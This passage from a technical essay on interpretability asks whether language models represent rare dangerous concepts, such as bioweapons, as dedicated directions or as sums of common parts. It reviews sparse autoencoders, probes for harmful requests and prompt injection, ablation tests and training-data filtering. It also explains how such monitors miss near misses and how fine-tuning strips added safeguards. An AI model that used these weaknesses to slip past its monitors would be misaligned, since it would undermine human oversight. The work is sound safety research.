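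If suppressing an ordinary biology entry makes a model worse at answering hazardous questions, its answers must depend on ordinary biology. That fits the composite account, but it also fits the layered account, because a dedicated direction computed from common parts would weaken if a researcher suppressed one of them.

### Dictionaries for one subject

Training ever larger dictionaries to reach rare concepts takes a lot of compute. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, changed the training text instead. They started with a small set of examples of a subject, searched the model's pretraining text for similar passages, and continued training an existing SAE on those passages. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens of general text may appear once in 10,000 tokens of well-selected text.

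One experiment used Gemma-2b, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 entries. Searching with 9,200 tokens of physics papers yielded 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The best simple search method compared passages by meaning and generalised better than one that compared their words. After training on the physics text, the SAE's entries promoted a clearly larger share of rare physics words than those of an SAE trained further on general text.

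Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude's training text, so they couldn't tell whether rare concepts lacked entries because the model had never learned features for them or because the SAE had been trained on too few examples. When Muhamed and colleagues changed only the SAE's training text, more rare words got entries, so at least part of the limit is in the SAE.

They also changed how the SAE weighs its mistakes. Normally, training reduces the average loss, so an SAE can do well while reconstructing a few rare passages badly. Their tilted loss gives the worst passages more weight:

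tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose three passages each have a loss of 1 and a fourth, about something rare, has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 with t = 1 and about 4.9 with t = 10, where the rare passage accounts for almost all of it. In the experiments, a larger tilt gave rare words a larger share of the entries. The entries also fired more broadly, which the researchers describe as trading precision for recall. They suggest labelling entries linked to a rare danger in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly.

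Their most concrete numbers come from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off the SAE entries that carried gender information, then tested the classifier on a balanced set. Accuracy on the group it handled worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE, and to 88.5% with a specialised one built from five example biographies and 8 million tokens of retrieved text. The specialised SAE had 908 active entries, compared with 602 for the general one.

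That gain nearly vanished when they retrained the classifier after the edit, with figures of 89.0% and 89.5%. They also chose which entries to switch off using labelled examples from the balanced set, which someone searching for an unknown danger would not have. Gender is also one of the most common properties in text. Muhamed and colleagues tested physics, toxic language, biographies and children's stories, but not weapons, and they point out that their method depends on the starting examples. If those describe only well-known methods, the search will mostly retrieve more text about well-known methods.

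Pathogens, production and concealment occur together nearly all the time in texts about secret weapons programmes. SAE training favours using few entries at a time, so an SAE trained on these texts would tend to give the three a joint entry, whether or not the model has a direction for the combination.

### Entries that merge and entries that divide

Training penalizes an SAE for the total strength of the entries it uses, so merging two concepts into one entry can lower the penalty. Say an activation contains "red" and "triangle" in perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Two separate entries would have a total strength of 2, while a single entry pointing diagonally between them would reconstruct the activation equally well at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, the length of the diagonal of a unit square. If red triangles are common enough in the training text, the lower penalty justifies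 using up an entry on them, even when the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, trained a tiny network to store four features of their choosing in two dimensions. Two features stood for colours and two for shapes. They then trained SAEs on the network's activations. When each input contained one colour and one shape, the SAEs mostly learned the colour-shape pairs. In a later version, 75% of the inputs contained a single feature, and the SAEs found the separate features more often, but still not reliably.

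Commenters on the post objected that the first experiment didn't show a failure. Its colours and shapes always appeared in pairs of equal strength, so nothing in the activations suggested that the separate features were more natural than the pairs. Anders largely agreed and wrote that the features in that dataset were not the ones the team had claimed. The version with single features is more convincing, although a two-dimensional network is very different from a language model.

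The objection also matters for dangerous concepts. If three parts never occur separately, "one concept" and "three concepts that always go together" describe the same data. Pathogens, production and concealment do occur separately in general text, so the distinction is meaningful there, but it is less meaningful in a narrow collection of texts.

Real dictionaries also contain entries that look like combinations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took a dictionary of 49,152 entries for the small open model GPT-2 and trained a second SAE on the entries' directions. This "meta-SAE" expressed each direction as a sum of about four, on average, of its own 2,304 directions. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

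To test whether these parts were meaningful, the researchers gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, descriptions of an entry's parts and asked which of five entries they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random entries, so the choice could be as easy as telling Einstein from rugby. A weapons monitor has to make finer distinctions, more like telling Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. Most of the parts listed for Einstein also fit Planck, which leaves the capital E as the main way to tell them apart.

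The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest could be specific to each entry, as a dedicated direction requires, and some could be error in the meta-SAE. The Einstein entry may therefore be more than a sum of common parts, but the result shows that an entry with a neat label can consist largely of them, and the entry for biological weapons might too.

Leask and colleagues also moved entries between dictionaries of different sizes. If adding an entry from a large dictionary to a small one improved the reconstruction, the entry carried information the small dictionary had missed; if it made the reconstruction worse, the entry duplicated something already there. In one case the larger dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the smaller one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Multi-Level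 Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only a third of the entries in a dictionary twice the size represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, but with fewer entries active at once. Doubling a dictionary's size is therefore less helpful for finding a rare dangerous concept than the number of added entries suggests.

Bussmann and colleagues describe another fault, called absorption. An entry for female names may fire on Mary, Jane and Sarah but stop firing on Lily once that name has its own entry. Smallpox has its own entry in the Claude dictionary, so a general entry for dangerous viruses could similarly fail to fire on smallpox, and readers couldn't tell this from its label.

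Their remedy is to train nested dictionaries. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on. This forces the early entries to stay general. On Gemma-2-2B, it greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that nested dictionaries still contain redundant and merged entries. They retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 entries seven times, each time keeping the entries that contributed most to the model's predictions. The final stable core contained only 197 entries.

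### Atoms and molecules

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, from October 2026, argues that features exist independently of the dictionaries that list them, even though those dictionaries change so much with size and training. Its "sidewalktree" example shows why it is useful to keep separate words for things that sometimes appear apart. Peng and colleagues use that idea to explain why SAEs vary and what should stay the same.

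The recovery principle, a theorem about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), assumes that every activation is a sum of a limited number of atoms, basic features with fixed directions, and that the atoms can be read back from the sum. An SAE has fewer entries than there are atoms, so it can't list them all. The theorem shows that under certain conditions it will contain the most common atoms rather than invented mixtures like "sidewalktree", and that a larger SAE will contain those atoms and some rarer ones.

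In symbols, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of m entries recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. For the dictionary to sort the atoms out, the number of entries active at once must also be about right, and any two atoms must sometimes occur apart. The researchers note that no method could separate two atoms that always occur together.

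The guarantee is weak for rare concepts. Suppose the second most common atom is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. Then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers roughly the √(m/C) most common atoms. If C were 1, a dictionary of 131,072 entries would be guaranteed to contain about the 360 most common atoms. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share, so the theorem's lower bound is probably far too low. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will contain an atom that is active once in a billion tokens.

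The researchers tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns each text into one list of numbers, mainly so that search engines can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers compared entries by the texts they fired on instead of by their directions, the share was 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding directions, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

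Peng and colleagues explain the entries that don't persist as "molecules", entries that mix several atoms. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has only one entry for them, the best it can learn is a mixture that fires for every pet. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general entry disappears. With three, it can learn all the atoms, and the general entry returns.

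Entries for the letters at the start of an input showed this pattern. The entry for "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 entries, and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed to keep more entries active. A small dictionary also had one entry for "transform" that was active on electrical transformers and the Transformers films too, while the largest dictionary had a separate entry for each.

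This seems to contradict Leask and colleagues, who found that entries in larger dictionaries are often combinations. The difference may come from how many entries are active at once. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared all had about 35 to 44 active entries, regardless of dictionary size, while Peng and colleagues let the number grow from 32 to 128. Peng and colleagues argue that too tight a limit forces an SAE to form molecules. Running the meta-SAE method on their largest dictionary would directly test whether its entries are combinations too. Instead, they use those entries as stand-ins for atoms when they break down molecules in the smaller dictionaries, which assumes part of what they want to show.

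They also argue that the penalty in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries was too high, so that neighbouring entries, such as those for places around the Golden Gate Bridge, are molecules that share an atom. If so, the seven or so entries about biological weapons may share one too. Each would combine a general "biological weapons" atom with something more specific, such as terrorism or accidental release, and the general atom would have no clean entry of its own. That would support the idea of a dedicated direction, at least for the topic. But the entries could equally share two atoms, "pathogens" and "weapons".

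The theory predicts that a rare concept that is an atom will get an entry once a dictionary is large enough, or once its training text contains enough examples of the concept. The entry should then appear in every larger dictionary, and in dictionaries trained on other text where the concept is common. A rare concept that is a combination should have no lasting entry. One may appear in a small or overly sparse dictionary, or in a dictionary trained on text where the parts keep occurring together, but it should split into entries for the parts as the dictionary grows.

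It would be useful to run this test on the biological-weapons entries, but Peng and colleagues ran it on embeddings, while a monitor reads the activations inside a language model. They call those activations a natural next step. The results may not carry over, because an embedding summarises a finished text, whereas a language model's activation at each token also has to help predict what comes next. Their matches were also better for common features than for rare ones.

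A dangerous concept also never occurs without some of its parts. A text about making a biological weapon, for example, is always also about pathogens. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE can still recover when such a narrower feature is active, but that the feature's direction is no longer unique. Subtracting any amount of the "pathogens" direction from the "biological weapon" direction and adding it back through the "pathogens" entry leaves every activation unchanged. Researchers comparing dictionaries for such a concept should therefore give more weight to which texts an entry fires on than to its direction. The proof covers features with one parent, but a weapon concept that falls under pathogens, production and concealment would have three.

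### What a missing entry shows, and what a present one shows

The strength of the evidence from a dictionary search depends on how likely the SAE is to produce an entry for a concept when the model has a dedicated direction for it, and how likely it is to produce one by merging parts when the model doesn't. Each of the three cases in the table starts from a 50% belief that the model has a dedicated direction and uses invented values for these two probabilities.

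| Case | Chance of an entry if the direction exists | Chance of an entry if it doesn't | Belief if the entry is missing | Belief if the entry is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly common concept, general dictionary | 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| Rare concept, general dictionary | 5% | 1% | 49% | 83% |
| Rare concept, specialised dictionary | 60% | 50% | 44% | 55% |

A missing entry for a rare concept in a general dictionary is almost no evidence about whether the model has the concept, because we would expect the entry to be missing either way. The SAE may have been trained on too few examples of the concept, or may have spread it over several entries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even with the right dictionary, it is hard to work out which entries make up an activation, and the nearly linear step that most SAEs use for this may be too simple. A developer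 who searches such a dictionary for an obscure weapon and finds nothing therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept, let alone the knowledge behind it.

Finding an entry for a concept is better evidence than finding none, but it is mostly evidence about topics. The match may also be luck, since a search through millions of entries has many chances to find one that fits. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that even untrained SAEs matched labelled concepts better as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 entries.

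Specialised dictionaries make a rare entry easier to find, but also easier to produce by merging common parts, so the last row of the table moves little in either direction. Researchers could improve on this by including many near misses in the training text, such as stories about secretive vaccine makers, so that the dangerous concept's parts often occur together without the concept itself. An entry that merged only those parts would then fire on the near misses too. An entry that fired only on weapons programmes would have to contain something more, though this could be another common component rather than a dedicated direction.

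## Can a probe tell a dedicated direction from a sum of parts?

A probe can detect a rare concept even when no dictionary has an entry for it, but this doesn't show that the model has a dedicated direction for the concept. A linear probe can detect "A and B" without error in a model that represents A and B only separately, just as a probe could detect a lone red circle in Olah's eight-unit code.

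### How adding up parts imitates the whole

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, say for pathogens and concealment. Suppose each component has strength 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe that reads the activation h along a + b computes

score = h · (a + b) = strength of a + strength of b

The score is 2 when both components are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. A threshold of 1.5 therefore selects exactly the texts with both, even though nothing in the activation represents the pair.

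A direction made by summing a concept's components becomes less reliable at separating the concept from near misses as the number of components grows. The sum of k perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √k, so we divide it by √k to compare it fairly with a single dedicated direction, because the longer direction would also magnify the noise. After scaling, the full concept scores k/√k and a near miss that lacks one component scores (k − 1)/√k, so the gap is 1/√k. The score along a dedicated direction, read alone, is 1 for the concept and 0 for the near miss, so the gap is 1 however many components the concept has.

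If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every score and put the threshold halfway across the gap, the probe makes a mistake whenever the noise pushes a score across the threshold.

| What the probe reads | Gap to a near miss lacking one component | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 components | 0.71 | 8% |
| Sum of 3 components | 0.58 | 12% |
| Sum of 9 components | 0.33 | 25% |
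| Dedicated direction alone | 1.00 | 2% |

These rates apply both to missing the concept and to flagging the near miss. If the harmless texts contain none of the components, the sum of nine has the larger gap. Its gap is then √9, or 3, which is three times the gap for the dedicated direction. A probe that adds up parts can therefore outperform a probe for a dedicated direction on an ordinary benchmark, where most harmless texts are unrelated to the danger, and then do much worse on near misses.

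A sum of three components does worst on near misses that contain all three. The secretive vaccine maker gets the same score as the weapons plan, so the sum flags both 88% of the time at the threshold above, and no other threshold would separate them.

The sum also doesn't distinguish one strong component from two weaker ones. One component at strength 2 scores 2 along a + b, the same as two components at strength 1. A textbook chapter that is intensely about pathogens could therefore trigger the alarm even if it doesn't involve concealment, while a text that touches on both components at strength 0.7 scores only 1.4 and goes undetected.

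However, a probe that adds up many signals may be combining signals for the whole concept rather than for its parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which single neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word but not to other word pairs that shared one of its tokens. The neurons also responded to some unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons identified one compound almost perfectly, because each neuron already distinguished the whole compound and adding them made their unrelated responses small by comparison. A dedicated direction can be spread over many neurons in this way, so the number of neurons a probe uses doesn't show whether it has found a dedicated direction or a sum of parts.

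### Testing with near misses

The arithmetic suggests training the probe on some near misses and testing it on others. Two recent experiments show how much difference this makes, though neither concerns a rare weapon.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built probes for harmful requests in five open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. On a standard test, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.6% of the time. Schwarz then tested 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one asking for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysis or moderation. The figure fell to 70–86%. Schwarz's thresholds, set to catch about 95% of harmful requests, caught 94–100% of the harmful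 requests in these pairs but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 with one version of Llama).

The probes scored the harmful request in a matched pair higher than its harmless partner 83–93% of the time. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well, and even thresholds chosen on other matched pairs gave an average error of 23–33%. We would expect this pattern from a probe that mostly adds up the amount of dangerous material in a request, although other explanations are possible.

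When Schwarz trained probes on labels from the matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. So the activations contained the information, but the original probe could fit its training examples without using it. Classifiers that used only the words of a request also got worse on the matched pairs, which suggests that the problem is at least partly in the examples and not in how the models represent harm. These results don't show that any particular harm has a dedicated direction, because a common feature that separates requests to analyse something from requests to do something could distinguish many of the pairs.

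The other experiment shows that one kind of near miss is not enough. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides an instruction in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes meant to detect when an agent has just read such an instruction. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same conversations, so they also differ from the attacks in timing and length. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, did nearly as well on the usual test as probes that used the model's activations.

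Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of near miss to their probe's training data. A "clean twin" was the same moment in the same task without the injected text, and a "look-alike" had the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. With the usual data, the probe flagged 57% of clean twins and 96% of look-alikes (medians over six open models). Adding only clean twins cut the rate for clean twins to 22% but left the rate for look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rates to 37% for clean twins and 12% for look-alikes. Adding both cut them to 16% and 9%.

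Training on each kind of near miss mostly removed the shortcut it was designed to expose. The final probe still flagged a median of 33% of a third kind, which never appeared in training: harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. For the weapon example, a developer would need texts without pathogens, texts without production, texts without concealment, and above all texts with all three but no weapon. Texts in which one component is unusually strong would also help.

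If a probe passes all these tests, the activations contain something beyond the components on the developer's list. That could be a dedicated direction or a common component the developer forgot, such as an interest in casualties. If a probe fails even after training on near misses, the developer can conclude only that this probe found no usable linear signal at that layer and token with those examples. A nonlinear probe might still succeed, as with the French and dog features that shared a single number.

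### The same parts in a different relation

Two texts can contain the same components and still mean different things. "We are making the agent they want to defend against" and "they are making the agent we want to defend against" use the same words and the same concepts of making, defending, "we" and "they". Only the relations between those concepts differ, and they determine who is planning the attack.

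Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a problem for any account that treats an activation as just a sum of features. If a duck is sitting on a capybara, adding the "duck" and "capybara" directions gives the same result in either order, so the sum cannot record which animal is on top. Researchers call this the binding problem, and it also arises with Olah's coloured shapes, where a red square beside a blue circle can be mistaken for a red circle.

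Since language models can usually tell who did what to whom, they must store more than the plain sum somewhere. Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways in which a network could do it. One is to transform a feature differently depending on its role. If x contains the features of whoever is making the agent and y those of whoever is defending against it, the network can store

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. In the first sentence, the activation contains A applied to "we" and B applied to "they". In the second, it contains A applied to "they" and B applied to "we". If A and B are random rotations, these directions will be close to perpendicular, so a linear probe can read "we are the makers" along a single direction.

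The activation here is still a sum of parts, but each part now includes its role. This differs from both a plain sum of the components and a dedicated direction for the weapon. Such a model could separate a weapons plan from its near misses without having a direction for weapons plans.

A network could also multiply features together. With m features, this creates up to m² directions, one for every ordered pair, so 10,000 features could give up to 100 million. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They call information that is present but that the usual methods can't reach "dark matter". A rare dangerous pair could have such a direction even if it had never been useful in training, because multiplication would produce one for every pair. But Wattenberg and Viégas describe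 their arguments as conjectural, and the evidence that real networks multiply features is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, mostly failed to find such multiplication.

The evidence is better for a mechanism that works across several tokens. In this mechanism, the tokens for two things that belong together carry similar tags, much as two database records can share an ID number. The tags may be arbitrary and change from one text to the next, so only the match between them is informative. A probe that reads one token at a time would then find no consistent signal for the relation, even though the model represents it. The probe would have to compare tokens to detect the relation.

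### Removing the parts

A more direct test is to delete the components from the activations and see whether a probe can still find the concept. The researcher estimates a direction for each component, then subtracts from every activation its projection onto the space these directions span. They then train a new probe on what remains, using examples of the concept and near misses that contain all its components.

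If the concept is only a sum of its parts, only noise remains after the researcher removes their directions, and the new probe performs at chance. If the concept has a dedicated direction perpendicular to the parts, the full gap of 1 remains. In practice a dedicated direction may overlap with the parts, since a direction for biological weapons might well point partly towards pathogens. If a direction of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 in the removed space, the remainder has length 0.8, which is still easy to detect. The test would miss a dedicated direction that lies almost entirely in that space.

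A remaining signal is harder to interpret. It could come from a component the researcher left out. The researcher can test this by adding more components to the list and checking whether the signal shrinks. The signal could also come from the roles described above. For example, the network might store "pathogen" along v for one role and along Av for another. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies "echo" features. Deleting v leaves Av untouched, so the new probe may detect Av instead of anything about weapons.

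The combination could also be readable by accident, as in the random layers of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Shi and colleagues report that, ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the width of such a layer halves the error. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence that trained networks also make "one or the other but not both" readable, which no sum of two components can do.

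A sensible control is to run the same test on combinations unlikely to have a dedicated direction, such as "pathogens and opera". If the remaining signal is no stronger for "pathogens and concealment" than for these combinations, it isn't evidence of a dedicated direction. A much stronger signal for the dangerous pair would be more suggestive, though it still wouldn't show that the model uses it.

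### Changing the parts and the whole

Researchers can find out what the model uses only by changing its activations and watching its behaviour. The household-cleaner experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is a good example to follow, because they suppressed the features for the danger and left those for bleach and ammonia in place.

For a rarer concept, a researcher could remove the direction that survived the previous test while keeping the components. If the model stops refusing the weapons request but treats other requests as before, the direction carries something that the components alone do not. The researcher should also remove the components while keeping the direction. The choice of layer matters because later layers may build the whole representation from its parts. If they do, removing "pathogens" at an early layer will prevent the whole representation from forming, and the model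 will behave as though it had only a composite one.

Adding a candidate direction to the model's activations on a harmless text is also useful, but it needs a fair comparison. The candidate might make the model refuse a request about baking only because it contains some "pathogens" and some "concealment". The researcher should therefore also add the sum of the component directions at the same strength and check whether the candidate has a different effect.

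A failed intervention is weak evidence against a dedicated direction, because the best direction for detecting something may be the wrong one for controlling it. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example with toxic language. Suppose each token's activation contains its own features plus a transformed copy of the previous token's. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, which is often a harmless word such as "the", may learn only the direction that represents toxicity in the copy. Subtracting that direction would leave each token's own toxicity features in place, so the model's behavior might change little.

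The size of an effect can also differ between models. Shi and colleagues report that removing one neuron that detects French text raised the loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A signal can be easy to read even if it has little effect on the model's output. A successful intervention on refusals would show how the model produces a refusal, but not whether it could carry out the task.

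### Do the effects of features add up?

If a model responds to a dangerous combination as a whole, the effect of the parts together should differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, developed a way to measure this. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active SAE entries at one layer and token. They kept some of these entries' contributions to the activation, removed the others, and ran the rest of the model. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE couldn't reconstruct. They tried 384 different subsets per prompt and recorded one number each time, such as how much higher the model scored the correct form of a verb than the incorrect one.

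Next they fitted a model that gives each entry a fixed effect and adds the effects. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that the best such model leaves unexplained, and it is 0 if the effects add up perfectly.

To see what larger values mean, suppose a refusal score is 1 when "pathogens" and "concealment" are both present and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction is −0.25 with neither, 0.25 with either one, and 0.75 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so even a perfect "A and B" rule leaves a residual of only 33% of the variation. With three required components, the residual is 57%, falling to 14% if the model can also give each pair its own effect. A rule that refuses when either of two components is present has the same 33% residual as one that requires both, so we can tell from the residual that components interact, but not how.

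Ma and colleagues tested 18 settings, covering six behaviours in each of three open models. The median residuals ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so most of the variation came from entries acting separately. The residuals were low partly because of the SAEs. When the researchers described the same part of the activation with randomly rotated directions, the residual was higher in all 18 settings. For matching verbs to subjects in Mistral-7B, it was 12% with random directions and 2.2% with the SAE's entries.

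The interactions were small but real. In all 18 settings, including pairs improved predictions of which combinations would have the largest effects, raising the average rank correlation with the true order from 0.978 to 0.996. Pairs also did better than the same number of randomly chosen triples. Interactions mattered much more when the researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B to change its accuracy on a set of exam questions. Including pairs reduced the residual from 64% to 39%, although it made the ranking worse for law questions.

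None of the six behaviours is dangerous. They include copying a name, choosing a pronoun and recalling a fact, and features may combine quite differently when they determine whether a model refuses. An average over 16 entries can also hide a strong interaction between two of them if the other 14 account for most of the variation.

A low residual doesn't favour the composite account either. If the SAE has an entry for the whole concept, that entry counts as one of the separate effects, and the sum can be accurate because an earlier layer has already combined the parts. The residuals were usually lower in later layers, which would fit this explanation. In Mistral-7B, the residual for recalling facts fell from 27% at layer 8 to 6% at layer 24. But residuals usually fell for random directions too, partly because later activations have fewer layers left in which to interact.

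It would be more informative to repeat the experiment on refusals with the entries for pathogens, production and concealment instead of the 16 strongest. If these entries interact strongly in early layers and a single effective entry replaces them in later ones, that would support the layered account. If their effects are additive in every layer and no entry for the whole appears, a sum of parts becomes more plausible.

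### Parts that change in company

So far we have assumed that a component looks the same whether it occurs alone or with others. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with pairs of phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the entries active on "shovel" should stay active, and some entries for "yellow" should become active too. Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on artificial data with known features.

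Bolik and colleagues tested this in real language models. They built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared which entries were active on the noun as the phrase grew. Typically, 20–60% of the original entries switched off. The share rose as they added adjectives, and was often higher in deeper layers.

In a small Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost entries had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Of these, about 80% had faded to near zero by the layer where they disappeared, and few showed signs of active suppression. So the model may already have used some of this information by then. Absorption, where a specific entry replaces a general one, does not seem to be the main cause, because the nested dictionaries designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping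 directions could explain losses this large.

The method counts an entry as either on or off, so one that drops from barely active to barely inactive counts as lost. It also covers only adjectives and nouns. Still, the sets of active entries carry some meaning. When the researchers grouped 30,000 snippets of text by their shared active entries, many of the groups made sense, including one about political conferences.

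This instability complicates the removal test. Suppose a researcher estimates the "pathogens" direction from hospital reports, but the model represents pathogens somewhat differently in a text about secret production. Deleting the hospital version would leave part of the pathogen signal behind. A new probe could detect that remainder, and the researcher could mistake it for a dedicated direction. It is therefore safer to estimate the component directions from near misses in which the components occur together, such as stories about secretive vaccine makers.

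## Does removing rare dangerous texts remove the capability?

Researchers can also learn what a capability depends on by changing the model's training data. If a dangerous capability depends on a few rare texts, a model trained without them shouldn't have it. But most of the capability should remain if it is built from common skills, because millions of other texts teach those skills.

A model trained without any page that gives a certain bakery's phone number can't work the number out. But it can work out 4,817 times 362 without having seen that problem, because it learned to multiply from other pages.

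Dangerous tasks usually require both facts and the skill to use them. Suppose a model knows the facts a task requires with probability f and can use them with probability s, so it succeeds with probability f × s. With f = 0.8 and s = 0.9, it succeeds 72% of the time. If filtering lowers f to 0.1, the success rate falls to 9%. But if someone gives the model the facts, f becomes 1 and the model succeeds 90% of the time, with or without filtering. These numbers are invented, but the real experiments show a similar pattern.

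### Leaving out the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. The models shared a design, but one was trained on the full text and the others on a version from which the researchers had removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filters used a list of technical terms that rarely appear in general text. Another language model extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such subjects, and 6,178 remained after pruning. The "strong" filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which had more scientific text, it passed those documents to a small classifier that could keep harmless ones.

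The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Many of the questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 and also used a harder format, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the answer it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice.

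| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options visible (guessing: 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately (guessing: 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the filtered models scored roughly at the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general ability. With the options visible, they kept 50% to 58% of the original lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the options, and some from ordinary biology that the filter left in. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the drop, since extra training on nearly 100,000 practice documents raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by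 about two points.

A low score could still mean that the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it, as seems to happen with most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap examined. Further training helps to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, because a model should recover what it already knows faster than it could learn it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers that filtering had removed. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within several hundred.

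I find the result with harmless text even more convincing. "Circuit breaking" is a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects. Training such a model on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection, but the same training didn't change the filtered models' scores. The articles hadn't taught the circuit-broken model the dangerous knowledge that came back, so it must have had that knowledge all along.

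The researchers also tried teaching filtered models false biology. This often raised the models' test scores, though it should have lowered them. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. Small score differences on this kind of test may therefore be weak evidence of differences in knowledge.

### How rare were the missing texts?

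The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, or about 34 million. Texts about making biological weapons are far rarer than that. The list of terms included "inactivated vaccine", "viral evolution" and "bioinformatics". In a test collection where about 36% of the documents were ones the filter was meant to catch, such documents made up only 44% of those the list flagged. On ordinary web pages the share would be far lower. The researchers chose to remove too much so that they would miss as little as possible, and the list caught 98% of the target documents.

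Filtering this broadly is sensible for a safeguard, but it makes the experiment a poor test of the prediction. The filter removed the rare dangerous texts along with much of the common material around them, including much of what would teach a model about pathogens in general. The scores therefore show that the answers depended on this whole area of biology, but not whether a model trained on all the ordinary virology but not the texts about weapons would have done just as badly. WMDP-Bio could not settle this anyway, because many of its questions are about ordinary virology and laboratory methods.

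A narrower filter would be more informative. O'Brien and colleagues released a model whose filter removed just 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage, but it isn't among the eleven models in their main experiments. An even better test would remove only texts that combine the components, keep those that discuss each one separately, and compare the resulting model with one trained after removing an equal number of texts about the components.

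### Handing the facts back

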